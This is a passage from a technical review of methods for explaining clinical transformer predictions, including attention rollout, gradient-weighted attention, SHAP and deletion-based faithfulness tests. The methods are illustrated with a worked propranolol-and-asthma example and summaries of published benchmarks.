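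The last layer's attention weights are also a doubtful guide to which inputs mattered. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. Above the third layer, the attention weights were almost uniform, probably because by then each position held content from many others. Abnar and Zuidema also blanked out each word in turn and measured how much the prediction changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the attention weights was 0.69 in the first layer but only 0.29 in the last.

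### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema's remedy, attention rollout, traces content back through the layers to the original tokens. It takes account of residual connections, which add a layer's input back to its output so that each position keeps some of its own content. Rollout assumes an even split between what a position keeps and what it draws from others. With the heads averaged, each layer's weights become

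$$\hat{A}^{(l)}=0.5\,A^{(l)}+0.5\,I$$

where I is the identity matrix (each position draws only on itself). Multiplying the layers together gives the rollout:

$$R=\hat{A}^{(L)}\hat{A}^{(L-1)}\cdots\hat{A}^{(1)}$$

The row of R for the read-off position holds one score per original token. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains that computing each score amounts to multiplying the weights along every path from the token to the output and adding the products.

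In a two-layer version of the propranolol model, the read-off position attends to tremor with its usual weight of 0.58 in the second layer, and the tremor position attends to the asthma with a weight of 0.40 in the first. After halving both weights, the path from the asthma through tremor has a weight of 0.29 × 0.20 = 0.058. The path through the asthma's own position has a weight of at most 0.04, half of the asthma's second-layer weight of 0.08. Using only the last layer's raw attention would attribute all of the indirect path to tremor.

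Rollout still uses only attention weights, so it cannot distinguish evidence for a recommendation from evidence against it. Its scores also do not depend on the output, so a system that ranks five drugs for a patient would show the same highlights beside all five. In most generative language models, and any others whose positions can draw only on earlier ones, Abnar and Zuidema warn that unless the developer corrects for it, rollout is biased towards the first tokens, which in a patient's record are the oldest entries.

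"Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers" also proposes attention flow, which treats the attention weights as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow from each token to the output. Its scores agreed with the blanking test slightly better than rollout's did in some layers. But its running time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, so it is too slow for long records.

### Weight times value

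All of these methods leave out the value vectors, although a head's output is the sum of each value multiplied by its weight. The propranolol patient shows how much this can matter. Suppose the model has one head and one layer, and each finding's value vector is a single number, the amount it adds to the log-odds of recommending propranolol. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that an event happens to the probability that it doesn't, so zero means a 50% probability.) Asthma has a large negative value because the model has learned that doctors rarely give propranolol to patients with asthma.

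| Finding | Weight | Value | Contribution (weight × value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential tremor | 0.58 | +2 | +1.16 |
| Heart rate 92 | 0.21 | +1 | +0.21 |
| Raised blood pressure | 0.13 | +1 | +0.13 |
| Asthma (old diagnosis) | 0.08 | −6 | −0.47 |
| Total | 1.00 | | +1.03 |

The contributions use unrounded weights. The total of 1.03 corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^−1.03), or 0.74, so the system recommends the drug. Asthma has the lowest weight of the four findings but the second-largest effect, in the opposite direction from the other three.

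Other weights would give the same result. A weight of 0.97 on heart rate and 0.03 on tremor, with almost nothing on the other two, would also total 1.03. *On explaining with attention matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) shows that this can happen in real models whenever the number of tokens in the input exceeds the number of entries in each value vector by more than one. With 64 entries per vector, nearly every hospital record is long enough. Naim and Asher still defend attention as an explanation. They propose removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the head's output, so that sets of weights with the same effect give the same explanation.

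In a real model a value is a vector, and a developer needs some way to turn it into one number. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, use its length. They write the output at position i as a sum over the tokens j and score each token by the length of its term:

$$y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\,f(x_j),\qquad \text{score}_{i,j}=\lVert \alpha_{i,j}\,f(x_j)\rVert$$

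where α is the attention weight and f(x) is the value vector after the head's output matrix has transformed it. They applied this to BERT, a widely used language model. Earlier work had found that BERT gives very large weights to the markers that separate passages of text. Kobayashi and colleagues found that these markers had short vectors and contributed little, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between weight and vector length.

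This matters for patient records because developers often put markers between visits or events. A display of raw weights may have to hide several markers that rank above the first finding. If the developer then rescales the remaining weights to total 100%, every finding looks more important than it was. Norm-based scores largely avoid this problem, but they have no sign. The asthma would therefore rank second with a score of 0.47, and a physician could easily mistake it for a reason to prescribe.

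### Gradient-weighted attention

To find out how a weight affected the recommendation, a developer can calculate how much the output would change if the weight changed slightly. This sensitivity is the gradient, written ∇A. It reflects every step the model performs after attention, including the feed-forward networks.

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, multiply each weight by its gradient, set negative products to zero, and average over the heads:

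$$\bar{A}=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left(\nabla A_h\odot A_h\right)^{+}$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, and the plus sign means that only positive entries survive. A head whose weights barely affect the output now counts for little, which removes the main fault of simple averaging. To combine the layers, the method starts with R equal to the identity matrix and updates it from the first layer to the last:

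$$R\leftarrow R+\bar{A}R$$

The row of R for the read-off position again gives one score per token. The gradient is taken with respect to a particular output, so the developer can compute a separate list for each drug the system ranks.

In the propranolol example, raising a weight by a small amount changes the log-odds by that amount times the value. The gradient is therefore the value, and gradient times weight reproduces the contributions of +1.16, +0.21, +0.13 and −0.47. The method then sets the −0.47 to zero. A display built this way would show three reasons for propranolol and leave out the contraindication, even though the intermediate calculation included it.

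Developers don't have to set negatives to zero. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) proposes keeping the complete gradient or its absolute value. In this example, the complete gradient would preserve asthma's minus sign, while the absolute gradient would keep only its size, 0.47.

Developers should also check which version of the method their software uses, because two versions go by the name "Chefer". The earlier one, from *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020), multiplies the gradient by a relevance score instead of the attention weight. It calculates that score by starting at the output and dividing the credit among the inputs of each layer in turn. The 2021 version is easier to implement. Both need access to the model's internals, a limitation that *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable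 Computer Vision* (2026) notes for the earlier one. A hospital that can only send records to a vendor's model and receive recommendations back cannot use either version.

### Integrated Gradients and SHAP

Attention-based explanations are usually compared with two general-purpose methods. Neither depends on attention, so a developer can use them to check an attention display or replace it.

Integrated Gradients compares the patient's input x with a baseline x⁰, such as an empty record. It moves from the baseline to the patient in small steps and adds up the gradients along the way:

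$$IG_i=(x_i-x_i^0)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\left(x^0+\alpha(x-x^0)\right)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

F is the model's output, and α here is the fraction of the way from the baseline to the patient. The scores are useful for a medical display because they have signs and add up to the difference between the output for the patient and the output for the baseline. Their weakness is that they depend on the choice of baseline. Explaining a propranolol recommendation by comparison with an empty record gives a different answer from comparison with an average patient. The intermediate steps are also unrealistic for a diagnosis code, since no patient is 40% of the way from no diagnosis to asthma.

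SHAP borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who cooperate. Imagine adding the findings to an empty record one at a time, in every possible order. A finding's score is the average change in the output at the moment it is added:

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[v\big(B_{\pi,i}\cup\{i\}\big)-v\big(B_{\pi,i}\big)\Big]$$

Here n is the number of findings, the sum runs over all n! possible orders π, B is the set of findings that come before finding i in that order, and v is the output when the model receives only the findings in brackets. The exact calculation needs the model's output for every subset of the findings. This is easy for four findings, which have 16 subsets, but the number of subsets doubles with each additional finding, so for real records software such as KernelSHAP has to estimate the result from a sample of subsets.

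SHAP also requires a definition of "absent", and its formula does not determine which definition is better. One option for the propranolol patient is to remove the absent finding from the record, so that the softmax redistributes attention among the remaining findings, and to set the log-odds for an empty record to zero. The asthma then scores −2.34 and tremor +1.99. The asthma ranks first because many of the subsets contain it alone or with only one or two other findings, and its attention weight in those subsets is much higher than 0.08. Another option is to keep the weights unchanged and set the absent finding's value to zero. SHAP then returns the contributions calculated above, with −0.47 for the asthma.

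SHAP is also slow. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* estimates that SHAP would take 300 hours to explain the predictions for 137,778 patients. Integrated Gradients was much faster, and gradient-weighted attention was about 15 times faster than Integrated Gradients. SHAP is therefore impractical for auditing a whole hospital population, but it would average about eight seconds per patient, which a physician reviewing a single non-urgent recommendation could probably tolerate.

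### The same patient under each method

| Method | Tremor | Heart rate | Blood pressure | Asthma | Place of asthma by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.08 | Last |
| Rollout, one layer | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.04 | Last |
| Norm-based | 1.16 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.47 | Second, without a sign |
| Gradient-weighted, positive part | 1.16 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0 | Missing |
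| Weight × value | +1.16 | +0.21 | +0.13 | −0.47 | Second, against the drug |
| SHAP, absent findings left out | +1.99 | +0.75 | +0.64 | −2.34 | First, against the drug |

Integrated Gradients is not in the table because it needs the token vectors, which the example leaves out. All six methods rank the three findings that favor propranolol in the same order, but they disagree about the finding that should stop the prescription. A developer who compared methods only on patients without contraindications might conclude that the choice of method hardly matters.

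### Merging tokens into findings

The example treats each finding as one token, but real findings often span several. To score such a finding, the developer can add up its token weights, average them, or take the largest. In ASCENDgpt's scheme, a creatinine result takes seven tokens. If each has a weight of 0.02, the sum is 0.14 and the result ranks above an asthma diagnosis whose single token has a weight of 0.08. With the average or the maximum, the creatinine result scores 0.02 and ranks below it. Adding up the weights favors findings that the software splits into many tokens, while averaging lowers the score of a finding that includes tokens with little information, such as the day or the setting.

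For methods with signed scores, summing the scores of a finding's tokens is the natural choice because it preserves the total, but it can hide a conflict. If one token scores +0.3 and another −0.3, the finding disappears from the list even though both tokens affected the output. In written notes, a finding's tokens must also stay with the words that change their meaning. A display that shows only "asthma" from "no history of asthma" would give the physician the opposite of the note's meaning.

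Several findings may carry nearly the same information. For example, the record of a patient with high blood pressure may contain the readings, the diagnosis and a prescription for it. Yang and Liu (2026), in *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology*, warn that SHAP divides the shared credit among such features arbitrarily, and advise grouping them. Without grouping, each of the three might fall below the cut-off even if together they were the main reason for the recommendation. The same can happen to a diagnosis recorded at ten visits. The ten entries should be merged so that the diagnosis is ranked correctly, but the display should keep the dates because the age of a diagnosis may affect how much a physician trusts it.

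### How many findings to show

A short list is easier to use, but it can leave out the finding that matters most. For the propranolol patient, a list of the three largest attention weights omits the asthma. A list that stops at 90% of the total attention also omits it, because the first three findings account for 92%. If the developer instead ranked findings by the size of their contribution, a list of two would include the asthma.

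A fixed threshold works poorly when records differ in length. Because the weights sum to 1, at most 20 tokens in a record of any length can have a weight of 0.05 or more, and in a record of thousands of tokens there may be none. If the display shows only three findings and rescales their percentages to total 100%, tremor rises from 58% to 63%, and the physician can't tell from the screen that there was a fourth finding. Showing the unscaled percentages with a line for "all other findings" avoids this.

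The cut-off can also fall between findings whose scores are too close to rank reliably. Yang and Liu note that SHAP values can shift substantially with small changes in the data, and they recommend resampling the data to get a confidence interval for each score. If the third and fourth findings swap places from one sample to the next, a list of the top three looks more precise than it is.

### Attention displays in clinical models since 2016

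Signed contributions appeared in clinical prediction before the transformer existed. Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *RETAIN*, built a model to predict heart failure from the records of Sutter Health, a Californian health system. It uses recurrent networks, an older design that reads visits one after another, to compute two kinds of attention: a weight α for each visit, and a set of weights β for the components of the visit's vector. The contribution of code k in visit j is

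$$\omega_{j,k}=\alpha_j\,W\left(\beta_j\odot W_{emb}[:,k]\right)x_{j,k}$$

where x is 1 if the code is present, W_emb[:,k] is the vector for that code, and W turns the result into a score for the outcome. This is weight times value with an extra set of weights. Choi and colleagues point out that α alone identifies the influential visit without showing why it was influential. They also grouped about 14,000 diagnosis codes into 283 before training, so the display could not separate diagnoses within a group.

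Choi and colleagues work through the case of a patient with heart valve disease and an irregular heartbeat, whose predicted risk was 0.2474. When they added two drugs for the irregular heartbeat to the record, the drugs received negative contributions and the prediction fell to 0.2165. They took this to suggest that proper medication can lower the patient's risk, but the calculation shows only that adding the drugs lowered the model's prediction.

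RETAIN's formula also holds the attention weights fixed, although they depend on the record too. For the propranolol patient, subtracting the asthma's contribution raises the log-odds from 1.03 to 1.50, but deleting the asthma and running the model again raises them to 1.63, because its share of the attention goes to the other findings.

The first transformers for health records had simpler displays. *BEHRT* (Li, Rao and colleagues, 2020) trained a transformer on the diagnoses of 1.6 million patients in the UK, with one token for each of 301 conditions, so no merging was necessary. Its display uses the last layer's weights to show how much the model draws on one diagnosis in a patient's history when it represents another. In one patient, it linked rheumatoid arthritis with joint and tendon disorders recorded much later. Such links may interest a researcher, but they do not explain a prediction,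 because the weights connect diagnoses to each other, not to the output.

*Attention-Based Explainability Approaches in Healthcare Natural Language Processing*, a 2023 review of 16 studies by Amjad, Ashraf and colleagues, found that attention had become the most common explanation method for written notes. Many of the studies used label-wise attention, which computes a separate set of weights for each diagnosis code the model might assign. Amjad and colleagues could not rank the explanations because the studies had no common benchmark. For structured records, Yang and Liu report that recent studies, at least in cancer care, most often apply SHAP to models built from decision trees.

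Newer transformers build clinical categories into the attention. *DT-BEHRT* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adds a summary token for each organ system, which can draw only on diagnoses from that system. For a 59-year-old man with three hospital visits, the respiratory token gave more weight to chronic airway obstruction and bronchitis than to a collapsed lung or fluid around the lungs. The paper presents this as matching the way clinicians reason, but that is a claim about plausibility and rests on case studies. The design could also miss the propranolol patient's problem, because the model adds a summary token only if the patient has a minimum number of different diagnoses in that organ system. With a minimum of two, a single old asthma diagnosis would get no respiratory token and would not appear in the organ-system view.

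Taparugssanagorn, Särestöniemi and colleagues (2026), in *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning*, report attention and SHAP side by side for the same model. It predicts sepsis up to six hours ahead from 40 variables that intensive care units recorded hourly. They assign one token to each clinical variable f and average its weights over the H heads and T time steps:

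$$A_f=\frac{1}{HT}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_{h,t,f}$$

They then average the scores over patients and rescale them to sum to 1. Heart rate scored highest at 0.214, followed by mean arterial pressure, oxygen saturation and lactate. These four were also among the most important variables according to SHAP. The two methods differed on glucose, white blood cell count, respiratory rate and temperature. SHAP gave relatively high scores to laboratory values that changed the predicted risk, while attention sometimes gave higher scores to vital signs that staff measure often.

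Taparugssanagorn and colleagues regard the methods as complementary, since SHAP measures contributions to the output and attention measures the model's internal emphasis. They advise against using attention maps as a standalone explanation. Their model also passes the data through convolutional layers, which blend neighboring inputs, before the attention step, so a weight on the heart rate token may partly reflect other measurements. The SHAP list more directly shows a physician what raised a patient's sepsis score. If the attention list ranks heart rate above a lactate result partly because the record contains far more heart rate readings, the ranking reflects how often nurses and monitors collect data as well as which measurements the model linked to sepsis.

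## Testing whether the highlighted findings drove the recommendation

The attribution methods disagree about the propranolol patient's asthma, and their scores alone do not show which list describes the model best. Deleting a finding from the record is a more direct test, because the output should change if the recommendation depended on that finding.

### Deleting one finding at a time

In the one-layer propranolol model, deleting a finding removes its term from the softmax, and the remaining weights grow until they sum to 1 again. Without the tremor, the weight on heart rate rises from 0.21 to 0.51, on blood pressure from 0.13 to 0.31, and on asthma from 0.08 to 0.19. With the values unchanged at +1, +1 and −6, the log-odds fall from 1.03 to −0.30.

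| Deleted finding | Its attention weight | Log-odds afterwards | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1.03 | 0.74 |
| Essential tremor | 0.58 | −0.30 | 0.42 |
| Heart rate 92 | 0.21 | 1.04 | 0.74 |
| Raised blood pressure | 0.13 | 1.04 | 0.74 |
| Asthma (old diagnosis) | 0.08 | 1.63 | 0.84 |

Attention ranks heart rate second, but deleting it changes the probability by less than 0.01. Deleting the asthma, which attention ranks last, raises the probability by 0.10. A little algebra explains the difference. If y is the log-odds for the full record, deleting finding i changes the log-odds by

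$$\Delta_i=\frac{w_i}{1-w_i}\,(y-v_i)$$

where w is the attention weight and v the value. The value of heart rate is 1, almost the same as the overall log-odds of 1.03, so the findings that take over its weight contribute about as much as it did. A large weight therefore makes a finding important only if its value differs from the average of the rest.

### The 2019 dispute

Researchers first tested attention in this way on architectures older than the transformer. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mostly used a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions, followed by a single attention layer. Two of their tasks used discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records. The model had to recognize whether a patient had a diagnosis code for diabetes in one task, and tell acute from chronic anemia in the other. The summaries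 averaged about 2,000 tokens.

Jain and Wallace first compared the attention weights with two other measures of importance, gradients and the change in output after deleting each word. On the diabetes task, the rank correlation between attention and deletion was 0.38 for positive cases and 0.44 for negative ones (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation). They acknowledge that most words in a long summary are irrelevant and that the arbitrary order of these words could lower the correlation. This noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the correlation with gradients rose to 0.68 on the diabetes task and 0.81 on the anemia task when they replaced the BiLSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately.

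They then changed the weights and left the rest of the model alone. In one experiment they shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. In another they searched for "adversarial" weights, as different as possible from the originals, that moved the prediction by no more than 0.01. In both experiments, the output often stayed almost the same. For one negative movie review, the original weights emphasized the word "waste", while the adversarial weights emphasized "was" and gave the same prediction. Similarly, the propranolol patient's alternative weights left the log-odds unchanged.

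Patients with diabetes were an exception, because shuffling the weights changed their predictions substantially and adversarial weights were hard to find. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few telltale words are enough to predict these cases. If so, attention may be most reliable when the note states the diagnosis outright, which is also when a physician can most easily check the diagnosis by reading the note. A follow-up with LSTMs, *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (2019), tested attention on five prediction tasks in two sets of health records. Attention substantially improved the predictions, but the paper concludes that treating the weights as explanations is unwarranted.

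Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set selected attention weights to zero in classifiers that either sorted questions by topic or predicted ratings from reviews. Zeroing the largest weight usually affected the output more than zeroing a random one. But in models that applied attention to whole sentences, neither change altered the decision in 84% to 90% of cases, depending on the dataset.

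Serrano and Smith also removed items in order of importance until the model's decision changed. Ranking items by attention weight worked better than a random order, but ranking them by gradient worked better still, even though it ignored the size of the weights. In every model that mixed words together before the attention layer, the gradient order changed the decision with fewer removals in at least 1.6 times as many cases as the attention order did. Ranking by the gradient multiplied by the weight, the idea behind gradient-weighted attention, often needed slightly fewer removals still.

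The amount of mixing made a large difference. With recurrent encoders, Serrano and Smith often had to remove a large share of the items before the decision changed. They had to remove fewer when the encoder mixed only neighboring words, and fewer still without an encoder, in which case attention was roughly as good a guide as the gradient.

### The reply to Jain and Wallace

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected mainly to the adversarial weights. A model learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, but Jain and Wallace had detached the weights and built a new set for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation need not be the only possible one.

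They ran four tests on LSTM classifiers, using both MIMIC tasks among others:

- They replaced the learned weights with equal ones. On diabetes, the F1 score (which combines the share of true cases found with the share of positive calls that are correct) fell from 0.775 to 0.706. On one news task it fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. Where a classifier barely needs attention, other weights will naturally give the same output.
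- They retrained the classifier with different random starting values, for eight models in all. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied widely from one model to the next.
- They gave the LSTM's weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. On diabetes it reached an F1 score of 0.753, against 0.404 with equal weights and 0.699 when it learned its own.
- They trained a complete model to imitate the original's predictions with different attention weights. This worked, but the weights differed less from the originals than those of Jain and Wallace. In the simpler network, the imitator's weights scored only 0.503 on diabetes, though on anemia they did as well as the originals.

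The third result is good evidence that attention weights contain information about which words matter. Wiegreffe and Pinter used the retraining result to argue that the adversarial weights were less remarkable than they seemed, but the same result is a problem for hospitals. If a vendor retrained a model on the same data, physicians might get different highlights for the same patient and the same prediction.

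Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply weakens the evidence from the adversarial experiment, but not the evidence from attention's low correlations with gradients and deletion, which they call convincing. They conclude that whether attention counts as explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and that their own results should worry anyone looking for a single faithful account. Claims to a regulator about what influenced a recommendation require a faithful explanation, so the reply offers them little support.

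### From recurrent networks to transformers

These experiments did not include transformers, and Serrano and Smith warn that self-attention and multiple heads could behave differently. *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021) describes a later study that included self-attention networks. That study found attention weights essential to explaining the output on tasks that compare two texts, but the survey still treats the general question as open.

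One reason to expect better results from a transformer is that it depends on attention, which was optional in the news classifiers. The position that produces the recommendation can draw on the rest of the record only through attention, so the weights as a whole must affect the recommendation.

Mixing between positions is a reason to doubt a display of last-layer weights, and it seems to outweigh the opposing consideration. In the 2019 experiments, attention was a good guide when each position still stood for one word, but in a transformer's last layer each position combines information from several words. Consistent with this, the attention weights in Abnar and Zuidema's six-layer model agreed with their blanking test far better in the first layer than in the last.

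### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Deleting findings one at a time is slow for long records, and physicians see a list, so developers usually test the highlighted findings as a group. Let x be the full record, H the highlighted findings and p the predicted probability:

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=p(x)-p(x\setminus H)$$

$$\text{sufficiency}=p(x)-p(H)$$

Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability when the highlighted findings are removed, and larger is better. Sufficiency is the fall when only the highlighted findings remain, and smaller is better. A developer can measure both as follows:

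1. Take a random sample of patients whose records played no part in training, and record the model's output for each.
2. Rank the findings with the method behind the display, after merging tokens. Deleting one of a diagnosis's ten entries would test very little.
3. Delete the highest-ranked findings and run the model again. Repeat this for several list lengths, including the length physicians will see.
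4. Keep only those findings, delete everything else and run the model again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the same number of findings chosen at random.

The random baseline is essential because deleting almost anything can change the output. Deleting one randomly chosen finding from the propranolol patient's record lowers the probability by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.31 for the tremor. Highlights fail the test if deleting them lowers the probability no more than deleting random findings does, however large the fall. There is no agreed pass mark beyond that, and Jain and Wallace admit that how strong a correlation to require is subjective.

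A list of findings can score very well on both measures and still be unsafe because it omits a contraindication. For the propranolol patient, the three findings with the most attention do not include asthma, which contraindicates the drug. Their comprehensiveness is 0.73, almost the maximum possible, because the probability is near zero when asthma is the only finding left. Their sufficiency is −0.10, because the model recommends the drug more strongly without the asthma.

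The metrics can also give a better list a lower score. Tremor and asthma are the two findings that change the output most when deleted individually, but deleting both leaves the probability at 0.73 because their effects cancel. The pair's comprehensiveness is therefore only 0.006, compared with 0.57 for tremor and heart rate. Comprehensiveness is high only when deleting the findings lowers the probability of the recommendation, so a developer needs a separate test for evidence against the recommendation.

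### Masking weights instead of deleting findings

Weight masking leaves the record intact. The developer sets the weights on the highlighted positions to zero, rescales the others to sum to 1, and runs the remaining steps of the model. Serrano and Smith rescale because the attention layer's output would otherwise shrink towards zero in a way that never occurred in training. Masking the propranolol patient's heart rate lowers the probability by 0.04 without rescaling but has almost no effect with it.

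In the one-layer example, masking and deletion give identical results. They can differ in a deeper model, where an early layer may have copied information about the asthma into the tremor's position. Masking the asthma in the last layer leaves that copy in place, while deleting the asthma from the record removes the information before any layer can copy it. Masking is useful for checking whether one layer's weights mean what they seem to mean, but deletion is the more relevant test of whether a finding influenced the recommendation.

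### Deletion and unrealistic patients

The main objection to deletion is that it can produce a record no real patient would have. Nobody spends two days in intensive care without a heart rate reading, so a model trained on real records has no examples of this. Deleting the heart rate might change the model's output because the record is unusual, even if the heart rate itself was unimportant.

The objection is weaker for an old diagnosis, since many real patients have a tremor and no asthma. But if the record also contains a prescription for an asthma inhaler, deleting the diagnosis leaves a patient with an unexplained inhaler. If the model has learned to treat the inhaler as a sign of asthma, the test would also understate how much the asthma affects the recommendation. Deleting the diagnosis and the prescription together avoids both problems.

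Developers can replace a measurement instead of deleting it. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, compared deletion with replacement by either the variable's median in the training data or the patient's own reading closest in time. They prefer the closest reading because it gives the most realistic record.

The three procedures test different things, though. Deletion shows whether the prediction depended on the record containing a measurement at all, including the fact that someone ordered the test. Replacement with the median shows whether it depended on the result being unusual. Replacement with the closest reading shows whether it depended on this particular reading, given the ones around it. If a patient's heart rate stays at 130 for six hours, swapping one reading for its neighbor changes nothing, even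 if the fast heart rate was the main reason for the prediction. A developer should therefore choose the procedure that matches the claim the display makes, and report more than one if the results disagree.

### Self-repair

Deletion can also miss a real effect, because later parts of a transformer sometimes compensate for what a researcher has removed. This behavior is known as self-repair. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* cites research on language models that attributes some self-repair to the softmax, which redistributes a removed item's attention among the remaining items.

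The propranolol patient's heart rate shows how this happens even in one layer. Deleting it from the full record has almost no effect, because most of its weight goes to the tremor, which supports the drug more strongly. If the tremor is deleted first, deleting the heart rate lowers the probability from 0.42 to 0.16. The heart rate therefore supports the recommendation, but the recommendation doesn't depend on it while the tremor is in the record. SHAP gave the heart rate a clearly positive score because it also counts subsets without the tremor.

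Deleting findings one at a time shows which ones the model needed for its recommendation, but it can miss others that the model used. If a record contains two findings that would each be enough for the same recommendation, deleting either one leaves the recommendation unchanged, suggesting that neither mattered. Deleting findings in groups helps if the same group includes both.

### The PyHealth benchmark

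*A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, a benchmark built on the open-source software PyHealth, applied comprehensiveness and sufficiency to clinical models. It used MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the intensive care database, to predict death, length of stay, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. For each of these three tasks, the researchers trained a transformer, a recurrent network called StageNet, and a version of StageNet with an added attention layer. They explained the predictions for about 1,000 randomly selected samples for each combination.

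The paper compared six attribution methods with random highlights: gradient-weighted attention, Integrated Gradients, KernelSHAP, LIME, DeepLIFT and GIM. LIME fits a simple linear model to the outputs for altered copies of the record, DeepLIFT is a faster method related to Integrated Gradients, and GIM adjusts the gradients to allow for self-repair. The score was comprehensiveness multiplied by one minus sufficiency. Gradient-weighted attention needs attention layers, so it applied to only six of the nine combinations of model and task.

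| Method | Beat random highlights | Lost to gradient-weighted attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 6 of 6 | |
| Integrated Gradients | 9 of 9 | 4 of 6 |
| KernelSHAP | 9 of 9 | 5 of 6 |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | 6 of 6 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 |

Three published methods sometimes did worse than highlighting random parts of the record. DeepLIFT did so three times, always on models with attention, and the benchmark suggests that self-repair is the likely cause. GIM, which was designed to correct for self-repair in large language models, showed no advantage on these much smaller models.

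Gradient-weighted attention was also the fastest of the leading methods. Explaining every prediction of death would take an estimated 300 hours with SHAP, 64 with LIME, and roughly three with gradient-weighted attention. Integrated Gradients was 36% faster than LIME, and gradient-weighted attention was about 15 times faster than Integrated Gradients.

The lead over Integrated Gradients is less certain than the difference in speed. If the two methods were equally good, a given one would still win at least 4 of 6 comparisons about a third of the time. The models also performed unevenly. The transformer predicted length of stay with 24% accuracy, compared with at least 58% for the other two, and no model had an F1 score above 0.17 for ketoacidosis. Highlights can accurately show what drove a poor prediction, but a hospital would want the comparison repeated on models good enough to use.

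The benchmark's favorable result for attention applies only to attention multiplied by gradients, because plain attention was not one of the six methods tested. A vendor that displays raw or averaged attention weights cannot cite these results to support its product.

### Plain attention in a one-layer model

Two papers from late 2026 tested plain attention on intensive care data. Joshi and Hauskrecht (2026), in *CVTA*, built a model with one single-head attention layer to forecast a patient's next measurements from each variable's latest value and recent trend. When they masked the three variables with the most attention and rescaled the remaining weights, the mean squared error rose by 0.0417, from a normal level of about 0.002. Masking the three variables with the least attention changed the error by about 0.00001.

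Joshi and Hauskrecht take this as evidence that the weights are faithful. The rise in error is large and fits the 2019 finding that attention works best on inputs that have not already been mixed. But the comparison with the lowest weights proves little, because masking a weight already close to zero can hardly change anything. Masking three random variables would have been a harder test.

The model computes its weights from which variables the record contains and how long ago staff measured them, not from the measured values. Two patients with the same tests at the same times would therefore get identical weights, even if one had normal results and the other was in shock. A high weight on bicarbonate can show that the forecast uses bicarbonate, but not that this patient's bicarbonate was abnormal.

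### Plain attention in deeper models

Yeo and colleagues tested deeper models on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. The models used data from the first 48 hours of intensive care to predict death in hospital, readmission within 30 days, and a stay longer than seven days. Four of them provided attention scores: a four-layer transformer that sorts values into bins; a pretrained version of it; STraTS, a transformer that takes exact values; and HyMaTE, which combines a transformer with another kind of sequence model. The researchers removed between 10% and 50% of the measurements, starting with the highest-ranked, and averaged the effect on the prediction.

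Each cell below gives this average comprehensiveness for attention, Integrated Gradients and random highlights, in that order.

| Model | Measurement deleted | Replaced by median | Replaced by closest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binned transformer | 0.191 / 0.112 / 0.006 | 0.085 / 0.100 / 0.022 | 0.053 / 0.060 / 0.002 |
| Binned transformer, pretrained | 0.068 / 0.061 / 0.005 | 0.033 / 0.086 / 0.014 | 0.019 / 0.051 / 0.003 |
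| HyMaTE | 0.143 / 0.066 / 0.004 | 0.082 / 0.098 / 0.023 | 0.051 / 0.049 / 0.002 |
| STraTS | 0.038 / 0.095 / 0.009 | 0.019 / 0.106 / 0.025 | 0.016 / 0.067 / 0.007 |

Plain attention beat random highlights in 11 of the 12 comparisons, so it carries some information. How it compared with Integrated Gradients depended on how the researchers removed the data. Attention did better on three of the four models when they deleted the data, but worse on all four when they replaced it with the median. With median replacement on STraTS, attention also did worse than random highlights.

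The researchers used the median as the baseline for Integrated Gradients, which may partly explain this reversal. With that baseline, the scores reflect how far each value is from the median, and replacing values with the median tests the same thing. Attention may respond more to whether a measurement is present, which would explain why it does best when the measurement is removed altogether. A vendor could make either method look better by choosing the test.

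Attention did worse on sufficiency. In the pretrained transformer's predictions of death on MIMIC-III, keeping only the 10% of measurements with the most attention lowered the predicted probability by 0.250, compared with 0.051 for a random 10%. At the same list length, attention also did worse than random selection on STraTS, but better on HyMaTE. A random tenth of the record probably covers most of the stay and most organ systems, so it still represents the patient, whereas the measurements with the most attention may all come from a few variables or hours. Integrated Gradients had the same problem on some models, which suggests that a short list from either method can be a poor summary of what the model used.

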